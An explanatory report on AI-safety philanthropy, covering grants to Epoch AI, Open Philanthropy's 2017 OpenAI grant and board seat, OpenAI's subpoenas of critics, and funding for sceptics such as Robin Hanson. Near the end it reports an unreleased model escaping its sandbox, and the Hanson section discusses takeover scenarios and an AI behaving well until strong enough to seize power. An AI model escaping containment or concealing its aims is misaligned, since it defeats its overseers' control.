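Average funding per year is a cruder measure, but it avoids guessing at grant terms. From June 2022 until just before October 2026, the funder awarded Epoch $25.1 million, or about $5.8 million a year. The October grant exceeds that rate if it covers less than about four years. Two recent grants of similar size, to BlueDot Impact and the AI safety research group FAR.AI, ran for three years. Longterm Wiki (2026) records the $28.7 million FAR.AI grant in its copy of the funder's database. Over three years, Epoch's October grant would be worth $7.6 million a year, about 30 percent more than before.

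### The April 2025 grant

Epoch received $8.5 million from Open Philanthropy, its largest award up to that time, in April, the month Mechanize launched. The timing is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy meant to show confidence in Epoch during the uproar, because it probably did most of the work on the award before the launch. Its investigations usually take one to three months, so this one probably began in the winter or very early spring. Epoch had also already said, in its report on 2024, that it was raising up to $10 million over two years.

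Epoch gives only the month of the award, and Mechanize launched on 17 April. The funder's staff may have approved the grant before then, without knowing about the company. If they approved it later that month, they would have had little time to reconsider. They could also have heard of the founders' plans privately, since Epoch and its funder were close. By January 2026 Epoch's four directors included Tom Davidson, who had advised it while at Open Philanthropy, and Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts Yudkowsky remembers as the funder's own view.

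The grant is better evidence of how Open Philanthropy responded to what was already public by the winter. Barnett's disagreement with MIRI was on record. In January, Sevilla had called slowing AI down a mistake, and Epoch had apologised for not disclosing money from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy still paid $70,000 in March to improve FrontierMath, the benchmark in question. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* reproduces the funder's summary, which describes a tournament for human mathematicians to provide a baseline for comparing AI models. The $8.5 million followed a month later.

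### The 2026 grants

The 2026 grants are a much better test, because by then Coefficient Giving had known for about a year that Epoch staff had founded Mechanize and that Epoch's director favoured faster AI.

The next award came eleven months after the one in April 2025, which was a normal gap, since the 2023 and 2024 grants were a year apart. In January 2026 Epoch said that it was raising $3 million and could make good use of another $10 million. By October Coefficient Giving had awarded twice that $13 million total, though probably to cover several years. By any ordinary reading, the funder did not punish Epoch for Mechanize or for Sevilla's opinions.

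The increase is weaker evidence of approval than it seems, because Coefficient Giving's overall spending was also growing. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, for example. Epoch's 2025 awards were about 2.1 percent of the $409 million that Manifund lists for the funder's catastrophic-risk work that year, and its 2026 awards are about 2.6 percent of the planned $1 billion. One large grant can change such a share considerably, so the safest conclusion is that Epoch kept a similar share of a growing budget.

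Coefficient Giving had stopped writing public summaries of most grants by this time, so its reasons are harder to find. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its work on AI governance and policy, came closest to explaining them in a testimonial that Epoch AI published in January 2026. He said that estimates of when powerful AI will arrive are central to the funder's strategy, and that Epoch's reports were "a frequent source of parameter value estimates". Epoch chose the quotation to advertise itself, but Muehlhauser was praising the usefulness of its data, which a funder could value whatever it thought of the director's opinions.

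Epoch's research was also easy for a funder worried about AI to like. In 2024 it concluded that companies could probably keep increasing the computing power used for training at the same pace until 2030, and its economic model showed how AI could set off explosive growth. People who fear AI often cite such results. Sevilla's support for faster development was a personal opinion that appeared in none of this work. Coefficient Giving showed that it would tolerate a director who disagreed with it, but Epoch never gave it a report arguing that the danger was small.

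The SFF first appears on Epoch's list in May 2026, more than a year after the launch. Its two grants that year total $646,000, about as much as Tallinn gave in January 2025 from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts. Some of the SFF money may be from Moskovitz, who became its second funder, alongside Tallinn, in 2026. If so, the grants are not independent of Coefficient Giving's decision. If the money is all Tallinn's, the grants are striking, because he favours limits on the speed of AI and Epoch's director opposes slowing it down.

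### General support and named projects

For a few months in 2026, Coefficient Giving seemed to be moving Epoch from general support to funding for specific projects. Up to April 2025, only 1.2 percent of its money for Epoch had gone to such projects, through the FrontierMath grant and $188,558 for what Open Philanthropy called "worldview investigations". The first two awards after Mechanize's launch, $2.74 million for a tracker of AI data centres and $600,000 for computing, were both for specified purposes.

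The October grant ended that pattern. Epoch lists it under general support, and it makes up 87 percent of the year's money from Coefficient Giving. The grant could have a narrower purpose that the list omits, since Epoch also lists the "worldview investigations" grant under general support with no further label. That seems unlikely for a sum more than four times Epoch's spending in 2025.

Epoch had already started the tracker in 2025, publishing estimates of large data centres' computing power, electricity use and construction schedules based on satellite images and building permits. In January 2026 it said larger donations would let it extend the satellite work to China and other countries, and the grant came two months later. Coefficient Giving may still have steered Epoch a little by choosing that item from a list that also included studies of AI adoption and training data. The published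 grants do not show whether it did, because they do not include the proposals Epoch made in private.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch also sells research, including to the companies it studies. Google DeepMind commissioned a report on AI in 2030 and an evaluation of one of its models. Elon Musk's xAI also paid for an evaluation, and Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Other clients include the investors Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater, and the British government.

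Epoch names these clients but doesn't say what they paid. In 2024, named donations account for about $4.2 million of the $7 million it raised, so up to $2.8 million came from clients and smaller donors. The same subtraction doesn't work for 2025, because named donations come to almost $10 million of the $10.3 million raised, which leaves implausibly little for thirteen commissioned projects. Epoch probably counted some grants or fees in a different year. That weakens the accounting argument about the disputed grant's date, but not the evidence from the older funding page.

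The client that caused trouble was OpenAI, which paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems kept unpublished so that they would not end up in models' training data. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its sponsor, and disclosed OpenAI's funding only after OpenAI used the benchmark to present its o3 model in December. The model scored just over 25 percent, while other leading models scored less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025).

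In January 2025 a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about the funding. Besiroglu, still at Epoch, replied that the institute had made a mistake and that it had been restricted from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract required OpenAI's permission for any public disclosure. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, so it does not excuse Epoch's silence towards them.

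OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the problems. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla acknowledged that this had reduced confidence in OpenAI's results on the benchmark. He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, give companies equal access and name the funders on release. Epoch has continued to work for OpenAI, which commissioned a harder set of problems and, in 2026, an audit of the FrontierMath data.

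The clearest published example of a payer restricting Epoch's speech involves an AI company, which complicates critics' charge that safety philanthropies control what their grantees say. Income from companies also gives Epoch an alternative if a philanthropy loses interest, which few safety researchers have. But that income has not replaced Coefficient Giving's funding, and a grant of $22.7 million makes Epoch more dependent on Coefficient Giving than before.

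### Neutrality

Sevilla published *What is Epoch?* seven weeks after Mechanize launched. He wrote that Epoch's staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would benefit society, and that the organisation was "decidedly neutral on this question". It would take on projects that sped AI up or slowed it down if their main purpose was public understanding. It would not recommend policies, but staff could give their personal opinions.

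The statement addresses a complaint from the Mechanize dispute that donors could not tell what Epoch stood for. Anyone who gave money after June 2025 could have known its position. Epoch has since repeated that position on its funding page and added a criterion for choosing partners that was not in Sevilla's essay, which is whether Epoch will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

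Epoch discloses that it holds part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, because it expects them to rise in the futures where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it also gives Epoch a small financial stake in the industry's success.

Epoch's neutrality is also a practical reason for a safety funder to tolerate Sevilla. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a research group, told Epoch that officials in Washington trust it because they do not suspect it of motivated reasoning. A forecast that AI is advancing quickly is more persuasive from an institute whose director wants faster AI than from a campaign against it. Coefficient Giving could keep funding Epoch out of respect for open inquiry or because neutral data serves its own purposes, and the grants would look the same either way.

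### The people who left

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil had left Epoch long before the 2026 grants, and nothing in Epoch's list suggests that any of that money went to them, so none of this shows how the same funders would treat them. According to Sevilla, a fourth employee also went to Mechanize. By the time Coefficient Giving renewed its support, Epoch had lost the people whose opinions and plans had angered its supporters most.

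This leaves two explanations. Coefficient Giving may not have cared what Mechanize's founders thought, or it may have cared a good deal and found Epoch easier to fund once they had left and Sevilla had written that Epoch was not "a company incubator". Sevilla's case weakens a strict form of the second explanation, because he stayed in charge after saying publicly that he supported faster AI. But he also said that he worried about concentrated power and gradual disempowerment, and he chose to stay at a charity and measure AI progress, so a funder could easily accept him and still refuse Barnett.

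There is no record of funders renewing Epoch's support while Barnett was on the staff and publishing essays against the standard arguments for AI risk, or of Barnett applying for a research grant of his own. Either would have helped show how funders respond to such views. Comparing Mechanize with Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch founder, left to start, does not help either. Apollo works on AI safety, so any difference in how safety donors treated the two organisations would mostly reflect their different aims.

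## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory, which later made ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy published in advance the questions it would use to decide whether to renew the grant, so outsiders can compare the plan with what happened.

### What the money was for

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from this partnership. It thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but the case for the grant "hinges on" the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety.

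Open Philanthropy reasoned that a few leading AI laboratories would probably be essential to reducing the risk. They could employ safety researchers, make their field respectable and shape policy discussions if transformative AI came soon. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted to be close to an organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Vicarious might also have qualified, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to tell.

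Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research, for careful analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research, which could also make AI more capable.

Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people and said that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", but it gave some reasons. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. OpenAI also had other donors, so it would not depend on Open Philanthropy alone.

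OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the partnership and this grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, so a grant restricted to safety research would have been easier to defend against the complaint that the funding sped up AI development.

### Disagreements and personal ties

When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasised spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy disagreed with that emphasis. It thought wide distribution might reduce the risk, but that institutions might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse and accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to this second possibility, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement. It still expected the two organisations to start from different assumptions, but saw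 this as an advantage because it would make their discussions productive.

Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI despite having disagreed with it on a question of strategy and expecting to disagree again, which is mild evidence against strict screening of grantees' views. But it also described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself and noted their concern about the risks of advanced AI, and nobody at OpenAI was telling it that the danger was small.

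Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers on AI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, who may have included others besides Amodei and Christiano. It consulted safety organisations and other AI laboratories too.

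Ties like these can unintentionally exclude sceptics, because a funder that hears of opportunities mainly from friends who worry about AI will mostly fund people who share that worry.

### The questions that would decide renewal

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the term. It planned to ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading groups, and how well the two agreed on key issues about AI risk. For renewal, the key questions were whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing that risk, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

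The renewal questions concern OpenAI's effect on the world, so someone who thought catastrophe improbable could have satisfied them by running a laboratory that made AI safer. The follow-up question about agreement comes closer to judging a grantee by its conclusions, and Open Philanthropy was open about asking it. It had a practical reason to ask, since Karnofsky was going to be a director of OpenAI, and disagreeing with the management about risk would have made that job harder.

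The "and/or" weakened the test, because OpenAI could have been making the danger worse and still have qualified, as long as Karnofsky was making it less bad than it would otherwise have been. That may be the right way to value a board seat, but a funder would find it very hard to fail its own director on such a question. The test also left out whether OpenAI would still need the money, so a decision to stop funding it would not show that OpenAI had failed.

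### What changed before the term ended

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise capital. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, a hundred times Open Philanthropy's annual contribution. OpenAI said that the nonprofit's board would keep its oversight and that most directors would be independent and hold no shares. Karnofsky was a director throughout the change, but his arguments in the boardroom are not public.

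The three-year grant ended around March 2020. No later grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI is known, nor any published result of the promised review. Open Philanthropy may have refused another grant, the two may have agreed not to continue, or OpenAI may never have asked. The lack of a known renewal is therefore much weaker evidence about the funder's attitude than Epoch's repeated renewals.

Karnofsky stayed on the board for more than a year after the payments were due to end. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, he resigned on an undisclosed date in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. By then Daniela Amodei, whom he had married in August 2017 according to the encyclopedia article *Holden Karnofsky*, was helping her brother Dario start Anthropic, a rival AI company. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board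 on 8 September. Some observers have guessed that Karnofsky endorsed her as his replacement, but the published grant terms promised him a seat and gave Open Philanthropy no right to choose his successor.

### Why Open Philanthropy may have stopped paying

The simplest explanation for the lack of a second grant is that OpenAI no longer needed the money. Ten million dollars a year was useful in 2017 but small after Microsoft's investment. Open Philanthropy had mainly wanted influence, and Karnofsky kept his board seat without further payments, so another grant would have added little. OpenAI's new investors also hoped to profit from its work, which made it a less natural recipient of charity, even though a nonprofit still controlled it.

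A conflict of interest explains Karnofsky's departure from the board better than it explains why the grant wasn't renewed, because the grant's term ended about a year before the Amodeis set up Anthropic. Daniela Amodei's job at OpenAI was an earlier conflict that would have made renewal awkward. She had joined by 2018 and was an executive there when the term ended. But Open Philanthropy made the 2017 grant while its director was engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher who advised the foundation, so it evidently didn't consider such ties disqualifying.

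Disagreement is the least supported explanation, at least for 2020. There is some evidence of conflict soon after. Willison's *Before Altman's ouster, OpenAI's board was divided and feuding* quotes a press report that the researchers who founded Anthropic had asked the board to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and left after they failed. The report cited three people familiar with the attempt. If it is right, people very close to Open Philanthropy had lost confidence in OpenAI's leadership by 2021, but that doesn't show what Open Philanthropy itself thought in 2020. Karnofsky was still publicly defending OpenAI in 2023.

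After 2021, a new grant to OpenAI would have been strange for other reasons, since Moskovitz became an investor in Anthropic and Karnofsky was married to its president. The absence of grants after that point is almost no evidence of how the funder treats people it disagrees with.

### The price of a board seat

In April 2017, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman 2017) argued that the low price of Open Philanthropy's seat was a problem. The $30 million grant was only 3 percent of the roughly $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced, and some people thought Open Philanthropy had got the seat cheaply. Hoffman reasoned that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count,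 the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

Several readers objected in the comments. One said that Hoffman treated everything as social manoeuvring, and that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it had no evident need for a foundation's endorsement. The same reader suggested that OpenAI might gladly have given Karnofsky a board seat for free, but charged for it to make it easier to refuse other organisations. Another pointed out that OpenAI's pledged funding was not cash in hand, so $30 million might have been a considerable part of what it could spend.

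Hoffman answered that the last objection only replaced one complaint with another. If the grant was too small to expand OpenAI much, it mainly bought an endorsement, and if it was large enough to do so, Open Philanthropy was helping to scale up an organisation that he thought would increase the risk. This dilemma leaves out Open Philanthropy's claim that Karnofsky's influence would outweigh the harm from either the money or the endorsement. Hoffman doubted that claim, but neither he nor Open Philanthropy could know how the board would behave.

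Another reader could not think of anyone who had taken the partnership as a sign that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he was less worried about people who already thought about AI safety than about someone arriving a year later, who would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of safety grants and take the listing as a recommendation. Critics have since said they saw this happen at conferences and on job boards, where the connection with Open Philanthropy led people concerned about safety to apply to OpenAI.

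### Whether the grant sped AI up

OpenAI's accounts suggest the money mattered more than the 3 percent figure implies. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its expenses, so it spent about $32 million in total. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that.

A grant that pays for a third of a laboratory does not speed up its work if someone else would have paid instead. An insider who had reread messages from 2016 and discussed the matter with Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". This person thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. Alternatively, the original donors would have given more. By this account, Altman was not desperate for the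 money, and his attitude was closer to inviting Open Philanthropy to join in, with no hard feelings if it declined.

OpenAI had started work before the grant, so its survival in 2016 was never really in doubt. A sceptical reader asked the better question of whether OpenAI would have had impressive enough results to attract Microsoft before its money ran out. The reader compared research to drawing balls from an urn, with each draw costing $1 million and having perhaps a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough. In this model, an extra $30 million raises the chance of at least one breakthrough from zero to about 26 percent for a laboratory with no other money, but only from about 87 to 90 percent for one that already has $200 million. The reader conceded that the effect is small if OpenAI could have drawn on much more than $30 million anyway.

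The insider, who had sat on the board of Vicarious, thought the analogy was bad. Investors had funded Vicarious through many rounds because its story and smaller successes excited them, without waiting for a single breakthrough. OpenAI could also, in theory, call on its founders' pledges. It would therefore probably have survived, perhaps with less money or on worse terms. Some of this testimony depends on Karnofsky, who has an interest in the answer, and nobody has published the messages.

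If the insider is right, the grant may have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit somewhat longer by postponing its search for investors, an effect neither side emphasises. The investors' money paid for the rapid growth that followed, so the grant could even have slowed that growth a little. This is speculative, as are the estimates of how much the grant hastened AI.

A defender of the grant, who thought it was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, considered the money's effect trivial compared with that of the safety-minded people who went to work at OpenAI. The defender guessed that these staff might have brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, though the grant was not responsible for most of them being there. The defender still thought their presence was probably good overall because of their influence and safety research. The possible speedup is a surprising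 concession from a supporter, and it partly vindicates Hoffman, since an endorsement works by changing where people choose to work.

The same defender argued that the grant would be well worth making if it made the race 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. A critic thought the real speed-up was far larger and that even 0.1 percent might outweigh the benefit, but said they were so uncertain that a decent argument could reverse their conclusion. Their disagreement depends on how much a small increase in attention to safety helps at a company whose main business is making AI more capable, which nobody had measured.

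### What the board seat achieved

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI leaves less time to prepare, and that this is bad, other things being equal. But he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, because he thought it had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. He also separated the grant from the question of OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions. His final verdict is garbled in the transcript that circulated. He seems to have placed the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones, though one reader of the same passage took him to be very uncertain.

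There is little evidence of Karnofsky's influence on OpenAI. According to the insider, he made room on the board for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The insider was unsure how much more could legally be made public, and said it is hard to establish what any one director has changed. Supporters pointed to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to spend 20 percent of its computing power on alignment over four years, but Karnofsky had left the board almost two years earlier. A sceptic also noted that the promise applied to OpenAI's 2023 computing power. With training computation growing about 4.2 times a year, that 20 percent would be less than a tenth of a percent of the 2027 total.

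On 17 November 2023 the board, which by then included Toner, dismissed Altman. The next day, one person who had supported the 2017 grant still thought the grant looked like a good bet, but feared that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would either start a less careful laboratory or return and remove the directors who cared about safety. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

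Critics cite Altman's return as proof that the board seat that came with the grant was worthless. Defenders answer that his return was not inevitable, since prediction markets had given him a reasonable chance of staying out. Others think the grant was sound and blame the way the safety-minded directors used and lost their seats. This last view is the most plausible, because the board came close to replacing the chief executive of the leading AI company, and a vote in such a decision is far more power than $30 million usually buys. Yet Altman's return also showed that the board's formal power had little effect once employees and investors opposed it, and OpenAI's creation of a for-profit company in 2019 had made those investors important.

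### Calls for accountability

After Altman's return, one forum writer argued that nobody involved in recommending the grant should be "allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making" again. They reasoned that OpenAI was neglecting safety, that this was predictable because people seldom give up enormous profits, and that decision-makers who face no consequences have no reason to choose carefully. The writer also calculated that $30 million would have funded an organisation the size of MIRI for about ten years at its 2017 budget, or about four at its 2020 budget.

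Most of those who replied thought the conclusion went too far. Some noted that OpenAI was a nonprofit when it received the money, and said the writer needed to show that the mistake was obvious at the time. At least one person, Hoffman, had objected in an essay within weeks, and another participant said they had argued publicly since 2018 against working with AI companies from the inside. But Hoffman had predicted a misleading endorsement, not that OpenAI would become a for-profit company with a billion dollars from Microsoft.

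One reply proposed judging leaders by how they had treated opposing views, since anyone who makes large decisions will sometimes be wrong. By that standard, Open Philanthropy did fairly well at first, because it published its reasons, doubts and conflicts of interest. It did worse afterwards, because it told the public what it would ask in 2020 but the public never learned the answers. According to another critic, someone raised OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which forbid departing staff to criticise the company, with Karnofsky in 2022. He replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used them and that he had not signed one. The critic thought that Karnofsky, as a former director, could easily have found out.

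Punishing the grantmakers would also make them more cautious about whom they fund. A programme officer who could lose a career because a grantee later sped up AI would be wise to avoid optimists, industry researchers and anyone whose views are hard to predict. One participant made the related point that funders already have reason to be too cautious, because people notice bad grants and overlook good ones that were never made. Those who want funders held responsible for OpenAI are therefore, perhaps unintentionally, asking for more of the screening that other critics complain about.

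Karnofsky's own views moved towards caution. In a comment on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he wrote that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were all up to him. He acknowledged that he had financial exposure to AI companies' shares, and said that what he advocated would tend to lower their value. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its safety policies. Working at an AI developer while favoring a pause follows much the same strategy as the 2017 grant.

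### OpenAI and the safety groups

In 2025 OpenAI began demanding information from organisations that criticised it. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was suing it, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. Encode, a small nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law, had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Some of them called the subpoenas intimidation.

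The requests went beyond the lawsuit's obvious needs. The founder of the Midas Project, another critic of the company, said that OpenAI had asked for all the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, replied that subpoenas are a standard way to gather evidence and that Encode had made itself part of the case by siding with Musk. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed the California law, saying the company had only submitted comments on harmonising the law with other standards.

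According to Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary described a broader purpose, which was to expose funders with "direct equity stakes in competitors". That group potentially included Moskovitz, whose foundation had helped fund OpenAI's early years, because he had invested in Anthropic.

Her suspicion is a commercial version of Sacks's charge, in which safety donors fund alarm because it hurts a rival. She is right about Moskovitz's shares, and a donor who holds such shares should expect the question. But a shared interest doesn't show that any group changed its position for money, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had offered little evidence for its theory. Calvin said Encode had no exchanges with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg of the kind OpenAI was looking for. He also admitted that if the aim had been to make Encode's work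 harder, it had partly succeeded, because the small organisation was spending so much time on lawyers and reporters.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife personally promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Brockman told staff around the end of September 2026 that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits pressure from inside the company.

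### How far OpenAI turned to acceleration

Open Philanthropy knew when it made the grant that OpenAI was already working to speed up AI development. After 2017, OpenAI changed the scale of that effort, the source of its money and its treatment of critics. OpenAI's leaders did not adopt the view that the risk was low, and by 2026 they were describing the danger in terms that many safety donors would accept.

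Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passed each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

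Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit would be, names no body to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". An agreement that bound every company would also protect OpenAI from more reckless rivals, which is an ordinary business reason to want one. However, OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and a company that only wanted speed would have had no reason to accept that.

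The complaint that safety money helped speed up AI therefore fits OpenAI much better than the accusation that funders punish dissent. OpenAI did not dissent about risk, and no decision about a second grant is public.

In September 2026 Christiano, one of the two OpenAI researchers named in the 2017 disclosure, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit to support its oversight of safety. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could still reduce that risk significantly. He asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. Outsiders could never judge Karnofsky's four years on the board that way because the board's discussions were private.

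## Researchers funded while sceptical of AI risk

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, told Open Philanthropy's staff in 2016 that he doubted the scenario many safety researchers feared most. Open Philanthropy funded him two months later. Nora Belrose, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at the research group EleutherAI, received nearly ten times as much after arguing in public against a pause in AI development. Both had stated their views before they were funded, so their cases mainly show how funders screen applicants.

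### Robin Hanson's doubts

Hanson was sceptical of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too fast for anyone to respond. Open Philanthropy's *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016) lists what he and the staff discussed that April: how complex the human brain probably is, how complex systems usually improve, and how much advantage innovations tend to bring.

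Together these topics form an argument against a takeover by a single AI system. If human intelligence depends on many separate parts, no single insight will reproduce it. If complex systems mostly improve through many small changes, AI probably will too. And if a new technique seldom gives its inventor a large lead, rivals will be close behind the leading project, and one system will have little chance to take over before others can stop it.

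Good Ventures' *George Mason University — Research into Future AI Scenarios* (2016) dates the award to June 2016. The three-year grant totalled $277,435, including $12,910 that Open Philanthropy added in July 2017, when the university raised its charge for releasing Hanson from teaching. The OpenAI grant, made nine months after Hanson's, was about a hundred times as large.

### The multipolar scenario

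Hanson proposed to assume that human-level AI would come from the steady accumulation of ordinary software tools, with costs and benefits distributed much as they have been in software so far. He would also assume that nobody dominated the making or use of those tools, so that many companies, states or other groups controlled advanced AI (a "multipolar" world). He would then work out what happened to society during and after the change. He called this a mostly "positive" analysis, the economist's term for describing what would happen without recommending what should. Part of the money was for a research assistant, and Open Philanthropy hoped the work would lead to a book.

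Open Philanthropy did not think Hanson's scenario was necessarily the most likely one. It wanted more careful analysis of how AI might play out, and it hoped others would apply his method to other scenarios. It admired *The Age of Em*, his book about a world in which people run copies of human brains on computers, but disagreed with some of its claims. Hanson had an outline ready before the foundation showed any interest. Without the grant he planned to work on something else, and the foundation was fairly confident that nobody else would pay. In this case at least, a sceptic could do the work because the field's dominant funder paid for it.

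Its main reservation was that it might later decide the scenario had been "foreseeably very unlikely", for instance because advanced AI turned out to be very different from other software. That concern was sensible, since the leading systems of 2026 are huge neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of data, not accumulations of software packages. Hanson's other assumption has held up better, since several companies in at least two countries have advanced AI and none controls it alone.

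The grant is good evidence against strict screening, because Open Philanthropy interviewed Hanson about his scepticism before funding him. But his view on the speed of takeoff was not far from that of Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, who also expected fairly gradual progress and worried about AI anyway. Open Philanthropy also counted it in Hanson's favour that he was particularly interested in scenarios where AI transforms the world. An economist who expected AI to have only a modest effect would have lacked that advantage. The grant paid Hanson to describe a future in which he thought a sudden takeover unlikely, not to argue that the risk was low, and Open Philanthropy could use that description whether or not it agreed with him.

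### What Hanson argued afterwards

Hanson is not known to have published the planned book. Soon after the three years ended, he published a study of job automation with Keller Scholl. As Hanson explained in *Automation* (2019), they collected 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job had been between 1999 and 2019. They reasoned that a revolution driven by a new kind of technology would change the amount and pace of automation and the kinds of jobs affected. They found no such change, and in *No Recent Automation Revolution* (2020) Hanson called the popular story of a revolution "bullshit, at least so far". Their data end in 2019, before large language models came into wide use.

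Hanson remained sceptical of AI safety funding while he was receiving it. In 2019, the year his grant ran out, he said in an interview with the research group AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably centuries away and that it was too early to spend heavily on AI safety, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. This implied that most of his funder's AI programme was premature.

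After chatbots made AI risk a popular subject, Hanson restated his case. He argued that the AI takeover story needs a technology that advances in large jumps, improves abilities across the board, and stays powerful and secret within a single project for a long time, and that each of these features is rare. He also doubted that capable AI systems naturally become agents with their own aims, or that their values change radically as they grow. He thought that large parts of the world had moved through earlier economic transitions together, and that the next transition would take about a decade, long enough for ordinary software testing to reveal a problem.

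Two objections to Hanson's argument came up repeatedly. The first was that his case against sudden jumps does not address the worry of people like Christiano, who accept gradual progress and still fear that AI systems will seize power. The second was that companies mostly fix the software faults that cost them money. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would cost its owner nothing before then, so normal commercial testing could easily miss it, and Hanson's position depends on owners noticing.

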